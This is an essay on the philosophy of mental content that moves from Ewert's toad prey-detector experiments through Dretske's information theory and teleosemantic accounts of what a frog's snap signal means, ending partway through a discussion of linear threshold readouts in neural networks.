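The frogs in these experiments lay still on a cork platform under a damp cloth, so the recordings could not show whether a fibre's firing made any difference to hunting. Jörg-Peter Ewert's laboratory in Kassel worked on that question in toads. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared how toads behaved when they saw various shapes with how their nerve cells responded to the same shapes.

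The shapes were black stripes moving at a steady speed against a white background. In each series, the stripe started as a square 2.5 mm wide, which covers 2° of the view from 70 mm away, and was lengthened in steps to ten times its width. It grew along its direction of movement in the "worm" series and across it in the "anti-worm" series. Behaviour was measured as the number of times per minute a toad turned towards the stripe, averaged over 20 toads. Turning is the first step in catching prey, so a toad that turns has already treated the stripe as prey.

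Toads turned towards worms much more readily than towards anti-worms, and their response to anti-worms fell steadily as the stripes got longer. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), summarising later work by Ewert, add that toads took the anti-worm shape for a threat. The two series use identical stripes. A horizontal stripe is a worm if it moves sideways and an anti-worm if it moves up or down, so the toad responds to a relation between shape and movement, which a still picture would not show.

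To express the preference as a number, Ewert and colleagues used

D = (R_worm − R_anti) / (R_worm + R_anti)

where R is the average response to a stripe of a given size. D is 1 if only the worm gets a response, 0 if both get the same, and −1 if only the anti-worm does. The formula works equally well for turns per minute and for a cell's impulses per second. They also measured how closely each class of cell kept in step with the toad's behaviour as the stripes lengthened, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect match. The cells were 30 ganglion cells of three classes and 59 cells from the tectum and a neighbouring region, the pretectum.

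With worms, every class scored 0.9, so an experimenter who tested only things that toads like to eat would have concluded that every class contained "worm detectors". With anti-worms, the pretectal cells scored 0.2, the three retinal classes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, one class of tectal cells 0.5, and another, T5(2), 0.9. Selection by shape may therefore begin in the retina, but the cells that best match the toad's choices are in the tectum. Ewert and colleagues found no cell, even in T5(2), that responded to only one configuration, and they described T5(2) activity as a good approximation to the *probability* that an object is prey.

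A correlation across separate experiments does not show that the cells help to produce the behaviour. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* provides stronger evidence, from recordings in freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe entered the receptive field of a T5(2) cell, the cell's firing rate climbed steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. When the same stripe was presented as an anti-worm, the cell fired one or two impulses and the toad stayed motionless. After the researchers destroyed the pretectum on the same side, neither the cell's firing nor the toad's behaviour distinguished worms from anti-worms. Electrically stimulating the tectal layer that contains these cells makes a toad catch at prey that isn't there, though the current must reach other cells too. Together, these results are strong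 evidence that T5(2) cells take part in recognising prey.

Even so, the cells responded only weakly to the worm-like stripe when a toad was inattentive. Ewert also cautions that they respond "preferably but not exclusively" to worm-like objects.

Research on zebrafish larvae still describes cells as detectors, and it has found that, as in the frog, cells that respond to prey-like stimuli can also respond to other things. The review *From perception to behavior* reports that larvae tend to approach spots 5–8° across as if they were prey and to avoid larger ones. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* calls certain pretectal cells "prey detectors" because their activity rises when a paramecium is close by. But in *The visuomotor transformations underlying target-directed behavior*, many of the neurons classified as responding to a prey-like dot also responded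 regularly to a disk sweeping past. *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit* reports that fibres responding to prey-like dots mostly end in different layers of the tectum from fibres responding to looming shapes, much as different signals go to different layers in the frog.

### From detectors to meaning

The theory that this kind of work suggests can be put in one line:

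State S means F if and only if F reliably sets S off.

This formula can be called detector semantics. It is deliberately minimal, and it is not any one philosopher's view. S can be the firing of a single cell or a pattern of activation across several. In the invented frog with two units, for example, S could be a pair of activations that sum to more than 1, which under this formula means prey.

The theory is attractive partly because it requires no interpreter, so it can give content to hidden units even when nobody has stipulated what they mean. It also lets researchers discover what a state means by presenting many inputs and seeing which ones activate it. And it explains why the experiment with the photograph mattered. If moving grass had excited the fibre as much as the fly-sized object did, "bug" would have been the wrong label.

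The word "reliably" is ambiguous. It could refer to the probability that S comes on when F is present, written P(S | F), or the probability that F is present when S comes on, P(F | S). These can be very different. A smoke alarm that sounds for every fire and every slice of burnt toast has a P(S | F) of 1, but in a kitchen with a lot of burnt toast and few fires, nearly all its alarms are false. The wording of the formula suggests P(S | F), but a high P(S | F) can't be sufficient for meaning, because a unit stuck permanently on would then mean everything. An animal deciding whether to snap also needs P(F | S) to be high, since it has to act on what the signal indicates.

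Lettvin and colleagues used yet another standard. They named each fibre for the quality that excites it most, and took the fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus has. This is a sensible way to name cells, but a cell may respond most often to something that excites it less.

### Dretske's demand for certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, chose the second probability and set the standard as high as it can go. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

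P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. Dretske gave an example from vision, a cluster of ganglion cells whose pattern of firing carries the information that there is a line in view. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature of the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 72°F, because its reading does not depend on the other room's temperature.

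Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a thing is red and 0.91 probable that it is round, and so carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that it is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is red and round. Second, he held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the text. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability across the chain can fall below the threshold after two links and to 0.39 after ten. Third, he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white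 ones, nobody can know from this alone that the ball is red, so Dretske saw no reason to say that anyone has the information that it is.

Suppes replied in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the précis, that this standard fits an idealised world. Physicists who count particles expect some false alarms and some misses from every counter, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. He accepted both consequences that Dretske wanted to avoid: we are less sure of a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises, and information decays as it passes from one source to another. This seems right about counters, and it applies equally to nerve cells, which also misfire. But it doesn't answer the example of the bag of balls. If a probability of 0.94 is too low for knowledge, Suppes has shown only that useful signals often fail to give us knowledge.

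Dretske answered the objection that nothing is ever certain. Every measurement depends on background assumptions. A voltmeter's spring could suddenly go soft, but engineers treat its stiffness as fixed when they work out what the needle indicates. Dretske called such background facts channel conditions and set the probability of their failing at 0. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, doubts that this answers the objection in ordinary cases. A doorbell's wiring may count as a channel condition, but children who ring and run away are a normal part of life, so the probability of a visitor when the bell rings is below 1.

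Dretske offered his condition as an account of information, not of meaning, and he warned against confusing the two. A false statement can have meaning, but information in his sense cannot be false. He thought a belief gets its content from the information that structures of its type came to carry during learning. His condition matters to detector semantics because it gives "reliably" a precise and very strict sense.

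### Two ponds

Debris plays the same role for frogs and toads as the children at the doorbell. Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* mentions leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water as prey-like things that a toad may approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector fires at 90% of the insects that pass it, at 50% of the bits of debris, and at nothing else. One frog with this kind of detector lives in a pond where 900 insects and 100 bits of debris go by. Another frog with the same kind of detector lives in a pond where 100 insects and 900 bits of debris go by.

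| | Insect pond | Debris pond |
|---|---|---|
| Insects passing | 900 | 100 |
| Debris passing | 100 | 900 |
| Firings at insects | 810 | 90 |
| Firings at debris | 50 | 450 |
| Share of firings that are at insects | 94% | 17% |

In both ponds, an insect sets off the detector nine times out of ten. If "reliably" refers to this rate, the firing means "insect" in both ponds. If "reliably" means that most firings are responses to insects, the firing means "insect" only in the first pond, even though the two detectors are identical.

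By Dretske's condition, a firing doesn't mean "insect" in either pond. The detector in the insect pond does about as well as someone who calls every ball from his bag red. A firing does indicate with certainty that an insect *or* a bit of debris is present, but if that were its content, firing at debris would never be a mistake.

The calculation also shows how little of the 94% is due to the detector. Before it fires, the odds that the next object in the insect pond is an insect are 9 to 1. A firing multiplies those odds by 90/50, or 1.8, to give 16.2 to 1. In the debris pond the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same factor, which depends only on the detector, raises them to just 1 to 5. A frog in the insect pond that snapped at everything would be right 90% of the time. Even when the detector doesn't fire in that pond, the object is an insect in 90 cases out of 140.

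Scarantino's theory separates these two contributions. He distinguishes the overall support that a signal gives to a hypothesis, which is the probability of the hypothesis once the signal has arrived, from incremental support, which is how far the signal has changed that probability. He measures the increment in bits:

log₂ [ P(F | signal) / P(F) ]

The information a firing carries about insects can be measured as the base-2 logarithm of the probability of an insect given the firing, divided by its probability beforehand (leaving out the background data to which both probabilities are relative). In the insect pond, a firing raises the probability of an insect from 0.90 to 0.94, or about 0.07 bits. In the debris pond, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.17, or about 0.74 bits. By this measure, a firing carries roughly ten times as much information about insects in the pond where most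 firings are at debris. This fits what the detector does for each frog. In the debris pond, a frog that snaps only when the detector fires makes 540 snaps instead of 1,000 and misses only 10 insects.

Scarantino argues that a full account of what a signal conveys should include both the overall and the incremental support it gives to every possible state of the world. This removes the need for a threshold, so Dretske's complaint that any threshold below 1 is arbitrary no longer applies. But a list of probabilities doesn't settle what the signal means. In the debris pond, debris has far more overall support and insects have the larger increment, and nothing in the list picks out one of them as what the firing means. Scarantino presents his theory as a starting point for theories of representation, so this is no objection to it on its own terms, but a detector theorist still has to choose between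 the two.

Any choice that uses P(F | S) must also specify which cases to count. A frog that divided its time equally between the ponds would meet 1,000 insects and 1,000 bits of debris, and 64% of its detector's firings would be at insects. Counting over a single pond, a season or the species' whole range would give a different figure each time. This is a form of the reference class problem, which Scarantino discusses in connection with the philosopher Ruth Millikan. She proposed counting the cases that the animal or species using the signal has sampled, which is less arbitrary than choosing a geographical boundary. Scarantino thinks this is a promising start, but prefers to make the probabilities relative to whatever background data are available to the receiver. Both proposals use facts about the user of the signal, which the one-line formula left out.

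If meaning depends on P(F | S) in the frog's present surroundings, wind that fills the insect pond with leaves can change what the detector's firing means without changing anything inside the frog. A theorist could avoid this by basing meaning on the factor of 1.8, which the wind does not affect. But then the firing means "insect" even in the debris pond, where debris causes five out of six firings, so a state no longer has to mean what usually causes it.

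## What the frog's signal is about, and how it can be wrong

Suppose someone flicks a plastic pellet past the two-unit frog, and its units take on the values 0.9 and 0.3, exactly as they do for a fly. These sum to 1.2, so the frog snaps at the pellet. Most people would say that it mistook the pellet for a fly, but detector semantics implies that it made no mistake. On that theory, the pattern means whatever reliably sets it off. Pellets do so as reliably as flies, so the pattern means "fly or pellet", which is correct when a pellet is there.

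### How the error disappears

Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a content that ought to be simple turns into a list joined by "or". Here is the argument with every premise stated:

1. A state means whatever reliably sets it off.
2. Flies reliably set off the pattern (0.9, 0.3).
3. Pellets reliably set it off too.
4. So the pattern means "fly or pellet".
5. A pellet is a fly or a pellet, so the pattern is accurate when a pellet causes it.
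6. The same goes for anything else that reliably sets off the pattern, so none of its reliable causes can make it inaccurate.
7. But a state with content must be able to misrepresent such things, as when a pellet passes for a fly.

Claims 2 and 3 are stipulated in the example, and few philosophers want to give up claim 7, so they usually conclude that claim 1 is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point about a woman who sees a small fox and thinks that it is a cat. If her thought means whatever causes it, then it means "cat or small fox", and it is true.

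One reply is that pellets are too rare to count. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) defends a statistical theory that doesn't depend on their rarity. On this theory, a state represents whichever object makes that state most probable. In both of the ponds described earlier, an insect is more likely than a bit of debris to set off the detector, so the firing means "insect" and a firing at debris is an error. Such errors are ordinary noise and don't require anything in the animal to malfunction. The theory works well for imperfect imitations, but the pellet imitates the fly perfectly, so the two probabilities are equal and the theory doesn't determine which of them the firing represents.

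Cash, in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, objects to describing a content as a list joined by "or". If someone learns the word "kangaroo" from a display of kangaroos and walruses, and later applies it to a wallaby, Cash thinks their concept means something like "beast that gets around by hopping on its back legs", which is true of the wallaby, and that it is misleading to say it means "kangaroo or wallaby or rabbit or frog". Similarly, "small dark moving thing" covers flies and pellets without a list. This content is more natural, but it still doesn't make the frog's response to a pellet an error. And if we stretch the description to fit every new thing that sets off the state, no response will ever count as an error.

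A second difficulty, the distance problem, would remain even if no pellet ever came near the frog. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image activates the units. The fly, the light and the image all reliably set off the pattern, so a theory that explains meaning by causes needs a way to determine which of them the pattern is about. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, describes a similar chain in crickets: a bat's ultrasound moves the cricket's eardrum, which excites auditory receptors, which excite a neuron known as AN2, and the cricket steers away. AN2 could be about the bat, the ultrasound or the movement of the eardrum.

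The distance problem can also affect whether a response counts as an error. If the frog's pattern is about the image on its retina, the pattern is accurate when a pellet goes by, because the pellet produces that image. A theory therefore has to solve both problems before it can count the frog's response to the pellet as a mistake.

Both problems also arise outside philosophers' examples. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) consider a person whose glasses flip the image entering the eyes, and who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain why we say that those states misrepresent where it is. Baker, Lange and colleagues also note that cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the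 image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture.

### Good conditions and learning periods

The simplest repair is to let only some of a state's causes determine its meaning. On one theory, a state means whatever can set it off when conditions are good and the system is working properly. In the two-unit network, a twig normally produces (0.7, 0.1), which is too weak to trigger a snap. If dim light made a twig produce (0.9, 0.3), the network would snap at it. On this theory, the snap would rightly count as an error because it would not happen in good light.

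However, a pellet fools even a healthy frog in bright daylight. We could define good conditions to exclude pellets, but our only reason would be that we had already decided the pattern means "fly".

Dretske proposed instead that the things that set off a concept while someone is learning it fix its content. A teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off during this period. If something else sets it off later, that is an error. In Cash's example, Diedre learns to recognise kangaroos where there are no wallabies, and later takes a wallaby for a kangaroo. On Dretske's proposal, her concept means "kangaroo", so she has made a mistake.

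Fodor objects that a causal connection covers what would happen as well as what does. If a wallaby can set off Diedre's concept now, one would also have set it off during her training if one had appeared. So the training never connected the concept to kangaroos alone, and its content is still disjunctive, meaning "kangaroo or wallaby". Cash quotes a reply by the philosopher Kim Sterelny that a correlation is not unreliable merely because it could have failed, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable.

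Sterelny is right about reliability, but accepting this reply means accepting that two people could respond to every possible animal in exactly the same way and yet mean different things by "kangaroo", because only one of them happened to see a wallaby during training. Many philosophers do accept that history can affect meaning in this way. A more basic difficulty is that, to the extent that the frog's response to prey is innate, the frog has no learning period.

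### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer, which used neither good conditions nor history, was that a state means the kind of thing whose link to it doesn't depend on the links from other things. Suppose that cows cause a person to think "cow", and that on dark nights horses do too, but only because they look like cows in the dark. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop as well. But if horses stopped causing it, say because the person got better glasses, cows would still cause it. The link from horses depends on the link from cows, but not the other way round, so the thought means cow. This proposal captures the fact that mistakes depend on there being a correct use, and it would allow mistakes to outnumber correct uses.

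The main objection is that the theory requires these dependencies to hold for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. In the cow example, the link from horses seems to depend on the link from cows *because* the thought means "cow". If so, the dependence cannot also explain why the thought means "cow".

The theory also gives surprising results for frogs. A pellet would set off the pattern even if flies had never existed, so the link from pellets does not depend on the link from flies. Both links depend on the frog's response to small dark moving things, so the pattern would mean small dark moving things, and responding to a pellet would not be an error. The same reasoning then makes the image on the retina the content, because small dark things set off the pattern only by producing that image, and the image would still set it off if they stopped producing it. A defender can reply that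 no single image plays this role for "cow", because people recognise cows by sight, sound, smell and hearsay. That may well be true of people, but the reply does not work for a frog that detects prey in just one way.

### Adding functions

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which a state's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. Most of its defenders take a part's function to be whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to favour parts of that type. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is why animals have pineal glands.

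This allows for error, which information in Dretske's sense does not. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, a signal can have the function of indicating flies and fail to perform it.

If the two-unit frog comes from a long line of frogs that survived by snapping as it does, its pattern could have a function under these theories. We would still need to know which function, and Dretske saw that this is harder than it looks. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line up with magnetic north. Following them leads the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up to their deaths. The magnetosomes clearly seem to misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But they do that by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which selection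 also favoured them for doing, and they still indicate that direction correctly when the bar magnet is present.

So the distance problem comes back as a problem about functions. In 1986 Dretske tried to solve it by requiring that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Imagine a frog that could learn to find flies by their buzz, their smell or the twitching of a leaf. No fixed list of images, sounds and smells would cover everything that could come to set off its signal, so the signal would have to be about the flies. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. The requirement also implies that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe, and Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988.

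### Frog food

Ruth Millikan instead asked what the consumer of the signal needs. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer and a consumer, which evolution or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau discusses monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. These responses make sense if there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, so the calls have those meanings.

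In the frog, the visual system is the producer of the signal and the machinery that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. That machinery exists today because it fed the frog's ancestors. The signal's content is what had to be true of the world for the machinery to feed them in the usual way, which is that there was food in front of the frog. The content is therefore "frog food here, now", and the signal is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet.

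This also deals with the distance problem, because frogs cannot live on light or retinal images. It doesn't require a strict connection between the signal and what it means. Even in the debris pond, every firing could mean "food", provided the few insects helped the frogs enough for selection to preserve the mechanism.

A drawback of the theory is that it cannot distinguish contents that lead to the same response. Usher makes this point about a frog that can tell flies from mosquitoes but responds to both in the same way, by eating them. The two-unit network's patterns for a fly and a beetle likewise both mean "food", because both lead to a snap. If a later part of the network responded to the difference between the two units, the patterns could have different contents.

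The most persistent objection is that the theory makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is waiting beside it. The mechanism survived because of successes that all involved uninfected flies and no hungry crows, so on this theory the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that a signal can have such a content only if the frog's visual system has the function of producing signals that match it. To have that function, the system would have to respond to something that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information.

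This reply needs a careful account of what it is to carry information. If most flies are healthy, a small moving speck makes it more probable that there is food nearby, and also that there is *uninfected* food nearby. So if raising the probability is enough, the speck carries both kinds of information. If more is required, Millikan's defenders have to say what, and show that specks meet that requirement for food. The reply also appeals to what the producer can respond to, although the consumer's needs alone seemed to determine the signal's content.

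Paul Pietroski attacked Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it protected them in this way. The theory therefore implies that the brain state means something like "no snorf this way", although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state means "red".

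Millikan accepted the conclusion that Pietroski found absurd. She argued that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, she reasoned, no animal could represent food *as* food, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. This is a fair point about food, but kimus are also interested in red flags, and the content "no snorf this way" does not explain that interest.

### A small, dark, moving thing

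Karen Neander thought that perception should get its content from what the visual system responds to. Roughly, a perceptual state means C if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C. A frog's visual system responds to whether a thing is small, dark and moving, but not to whether it is nutritious, since a nutritious fly and a plastic one that moves the same way have the same effect on the eye. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog has ever had, so the signal means "small, dark, moving thing".

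On its own this leaves the distance problem unsolved, because the system responds to light and images as well. Neander therefore added the condition that when a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another, the content is the more distant item. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a way of responding to the small dark thing, not the other way round, so the signal is about the small dark thing. Some critics doubt that this condition fits with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but argues that the theory still gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

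On Neander's theory, the signal was right about the pellet, which was small, dark and moving. The theory leaves some room for error, though many people take this case to show that it leaves too little. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch all sorts of things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs. These are not small dark things, so a signal that they set off would be mistaken.

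It is also not obvious that the frog misperceives the pellet. Someone who eats a poisonous berry may have seen its colour and shape correctly. The action failed because, although things that look like that are usually good to eat, this one was not. The same could be true of the frog. If so, we are right to feel that something went wrong when it ate the pellet, but its perception was accurate.

Neander also argued that "small, dark, moving thing" is the kind of content that vision science needs. Standard theories of vision hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents deeper properties, such as whether the object is edible. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal might represent only that there is food, and no surface features. *How Frogs See the World* (2012), by Schulte, uses this kind of consideration to test theories of content empirically, which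 is better than relying on intuitions about what frogs think. But the test favours Neander partly because it concerns how the visual system processes information, whereas a biologist explaining why frogs have such a system at all would need to mention food.

Nicholas Agar combined the two answers. Selection favoured the frog's mechanism because small, dark, moving things set it off *and* because they were food, so Agar held that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez proposed instead that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which for the frog is something like "fly". The theories agree about most of what a frog meets, and one has to choose cases with some care to separate them:

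| What sets off the signal | "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark, moving frog food" (Agar) | "Fly" (Manolo Martínez) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark beetle | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| A pellet | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A large pale moth, because of a fault in the eye | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
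| A hand, after brain damage | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The moth is the awkward case for Agar because its colour makes the signal false even though the frog gets a good meal. Agar's content doesn't mention faults, so the signal would be equally false if the moth had set it off in a healthy eye. This weakens the defence that the frog was lucky, and that a signal produced by a fault shouldn't count as accurate just because things turn out well.

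### Can selection choose between flies and dark specks?

Fodor argued that no appeal to natural selection could settle such questions. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small dark moving things, and nothing else there is. A frog that snaps at one then snaps at the other. As Usher reports the point, natural selection depends on how many flies the frog eats, not on how we describe them. So if the signal's content depends on its function, and that function could equally well be to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things, the content is indeterminate.

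Imagine a pond with 900 specks, all of them flies, and two frogs. One frog responds to how things look, and the other responds to fly DNA. Both snap at the same 900 objects and eat equally well, so natural selection would not favour either. Fodor added that the frogs would differ only in a pond where some specks were not flies, and that defenders of a purely historical theory are not entitled to appeal to what would have happened there.

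Neander replies that history includes what caused what, as well as what occurred together. No frog has ever responded to fly DNA. The mechanism that spread through the population worked by responding to how things look, and this is a fact about the actual past, even if flies and specks always occurred together. I think this answers the charge as Fodor stated it.

The causes of the mechanism's success don't show that the frog's signal means "fly", however. Usher, following Agar, points out that the frog benefits because what it catches is nutritious, and that being a fly contributes no more to this benefit than being a dark moving dot. The remaining candidates are the property that triggers the signal (being a dark moving dot) and the property that makes snapping worthwhile (being nutritious). Both helped cause the mechanism's success, so we can't decide between them by citing causes.

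This problem arises even if flies and specks don't always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a change in antelopes' haemoglobin that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them climb higher and reach better grass, which helped them survive and breed. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Likewise, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to specks, for helping to catch them, and for getting the frog fed. Neander bases content on the first of these steps and Millikan on a later one.

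In the discussion below Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Ken Aizawa argued that even if the purpose of the frog's eye is to get it flies, the eye could do this by representing moving black dots, because snapping at dots gets the frog flies often enough. This correctly explains why snapping works on average, but a defender of Millikan can answer that it doesn't explain why any particular snap fed the frog. Each meal that helped an ancestor did so because the thing in its mouth was food.

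In the same discussion, Egan raised a more general worry. Any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and temporal stages of cows, or undetached parts of cows, so no such relation can determine the fine-grained contents we ordinarily attribute. Dan Ryder replied that the most natural explanation of why selection favoured a system for tracking objects mentions objects, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons and do not mention undetached parts of protons. This is reasonable, because every science relies on some distinction between natural and contrived ways of describing causes. But it does not help us choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's signal, because both descriptions are natural.

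### A defect in the theories or a fact about frogs

These arguments have gone on for decades without agreement. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga tries to resolve the indeterminacy by combining Millikan's approach with Manolo Martínez's, and again arrives at a content something like "fly". Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, proposes a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics. Millikan (2024) returned to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*. According to Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Millikan's position in that article differs from her earlier one.

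Bergman suggests that there may be no single right answer to what the frog's signal is about. Bergman breaks a successful meal into steps: a dark speck crosses the field of view and casts an image, the image produces a neural state, the state moves the tongue, the tongue catches the speck, the speck turns out to be an insect, and the insect nourishes the frog. "There is a speck" and "there is an insect" each describe part of what normally happens when the state occurs. Bergman would let the state have both contents, and treats them as a "mosaic" of standards that it can meet or fail separately. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is correct about the speck but incorrect about the insect.

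Bergman argues that a state with several compatible contents can allow for error, make sense of behaviour and carry information at least as well as a state with one definite content. The frog's state makes both a speck and an insect more probable, and snapping makes sense given either. Artiga similarly holds, in a footnote about the cricket, that whether AN2 means "bat", "predator" or "deadly flying mammal" makes no difference to explaining the cricket's flight. The mosaic still excludes anything that played no part in the frog's success, such as the phase of the moon.

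Giving a signal several contents raises two problems. First, philosophers usually think of truth as all or nothing, and a signal that is correct in one respect and incorrect in another is not simply true or false. Bergman answers that being correct may not be the same as being true, especially for states that are not much like sentences. Second, the theory needs some way to limit the contents. The retinal image also played a part in every successful meal, and Bergman allows that there may be good reasons to exclude contents so close to the eye, but does not settle what those reasons are.

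For the frog, I find the indeterminacy acceptable. It snapped at the pellet because the pellet was small, dark and moving, and the snap did it no good because the pellet was not food. Nothing about the frog remains unexplained if we don't say whether its signal was about small, dark, moving things or about food. Those who insist on one answer need to identify a fact about frogs that would be different if the answer were different. For example, if frogs that had swallowed several pellets learned to ignore specks that moved like pellets, then whether a snap produced food would affect how the signal worked in future, and this would be a reason to prefer "food". The two-unit network gives us no such reason, because its snap rule stays the same whatever the snap catches.

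Treating both descriptions as equally good would be much harder to accept for people than for the frog. If "that's a fly" and "that's a small dark thing" were equally good accounts of what someone believed, we could not explain why they gave up the first belief but kept the second when they learned that the thing was a pellet. Bergman (2021) argued that indeterminacy in the frog need not spread to human beliefs, and this example suggests why. People have separate states for flies and for small dark things, and can have either without the other, whereas the frog has only one signal and one use for it.

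## Detectors made of many units

When we call the frog's snap a response to one signal, we assume we know which facts about the frog's two activations make up that signal. This is easy to know with a single cell, which either fires or doesn't, but harder with patterns, because an investigator can group them in many ways.

### Regions and directions

The snap rule gives each unit a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1. Plotted on a graph, the patterns that pass the rule fill the region above a slanting line. Detector semantics then needs only one change, which is to count the pattern's being anywhere in that region as the detecting state. That state means whatever reliably puts the pattern there.

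The weights also define a direction. From the twig (0.7, 0.1) to the fly (0.9, 0.3), both activations rise by 0.2, so the total rises by 0.4. From the fly to the beetle (0.3, 0.9), the first activation falls by 0.6 and the second rises by 0.6, so the total stays the same. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now look for such directions in large networks, because single units often don't match any one property of the input.

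A detecting region can have more than one edge. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith 2000) describes a three-layer network that detects the number 2. The first layer encodes a number x between 1 and 10, the second computes its distance from 2, and the third gives 1 if that distance is less than 0.20 and −1 otherwise, so the detecting region is the interval from 1.80 to 2.20. Eliasmith would say that a network whose interval began at 1.81 had the same category, because it would sort almost everything the same way. Similarly, any threshold between 0.8 and 1.2 sorts the frog's four objects correctly. But a moth that produced (0.5, 0.45) would pass a threshold of 0.9 and fail one of 1.1, so tests with the four objects can't show exactly where the region ends.

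### One pattern, many readouts

The snap rule is only one of many readouts that the same two units allow.

| Weights | Threshold | Objects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | Fly, beetle |
| 1, −1 | 0 | Fly, twig |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | Fly |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | Fly, twig, beetle |
| 0, −1 | −0.8 | Fly, twig, shadow |

There are 16 ways to divide four objects into those that pass and those that fail, including the two in which all pass or all fail. A straight line can make 14 of these divisions. In the other two, the fly and the shadow pass while the beetle and the twig fail, or the reverse. The activations of each pair add up to (1.0, 1.0), so no line can separate the pairs, for the same reason that no weights could separate "wig" and "leg" from "weg" and "lig".

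A fly passes in seven of the 14 divisions, so by the one-line formula its pattern means "fly", "prey", "fly or twig", "anything but a beetle" and three other things at once. This differs from the disjunction problem, in which one state has several causes. Here one pattern puts the frog in several states, so the difficulty would remain even in a world without pellets. The contents are all true when a fly is there, but if a trick of the light made a twig produce the fly's pattern, the frog would be wrong about "prey" and right about "fly or twig".

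More units allow more readouts. If the frog has a third unit, with an activation of 0.8 for the fly and 0.2 for everything else, weights of −2, −1 and 2 give totals of −0.5 for the fly and the shadow, and −1.1 for the beetle and the twig. A threshold of −0.8 separates the pairs, and reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold gives the opposite division. All 16 divisions of the four stimuli are available, even though the third unit responds to shadows exactly as it does to beetles and twigs.

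Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count, using a theorem whose proof goes back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For p patterns over n units, a weighted sum with a threshold can achieve

2 [ C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n) ]

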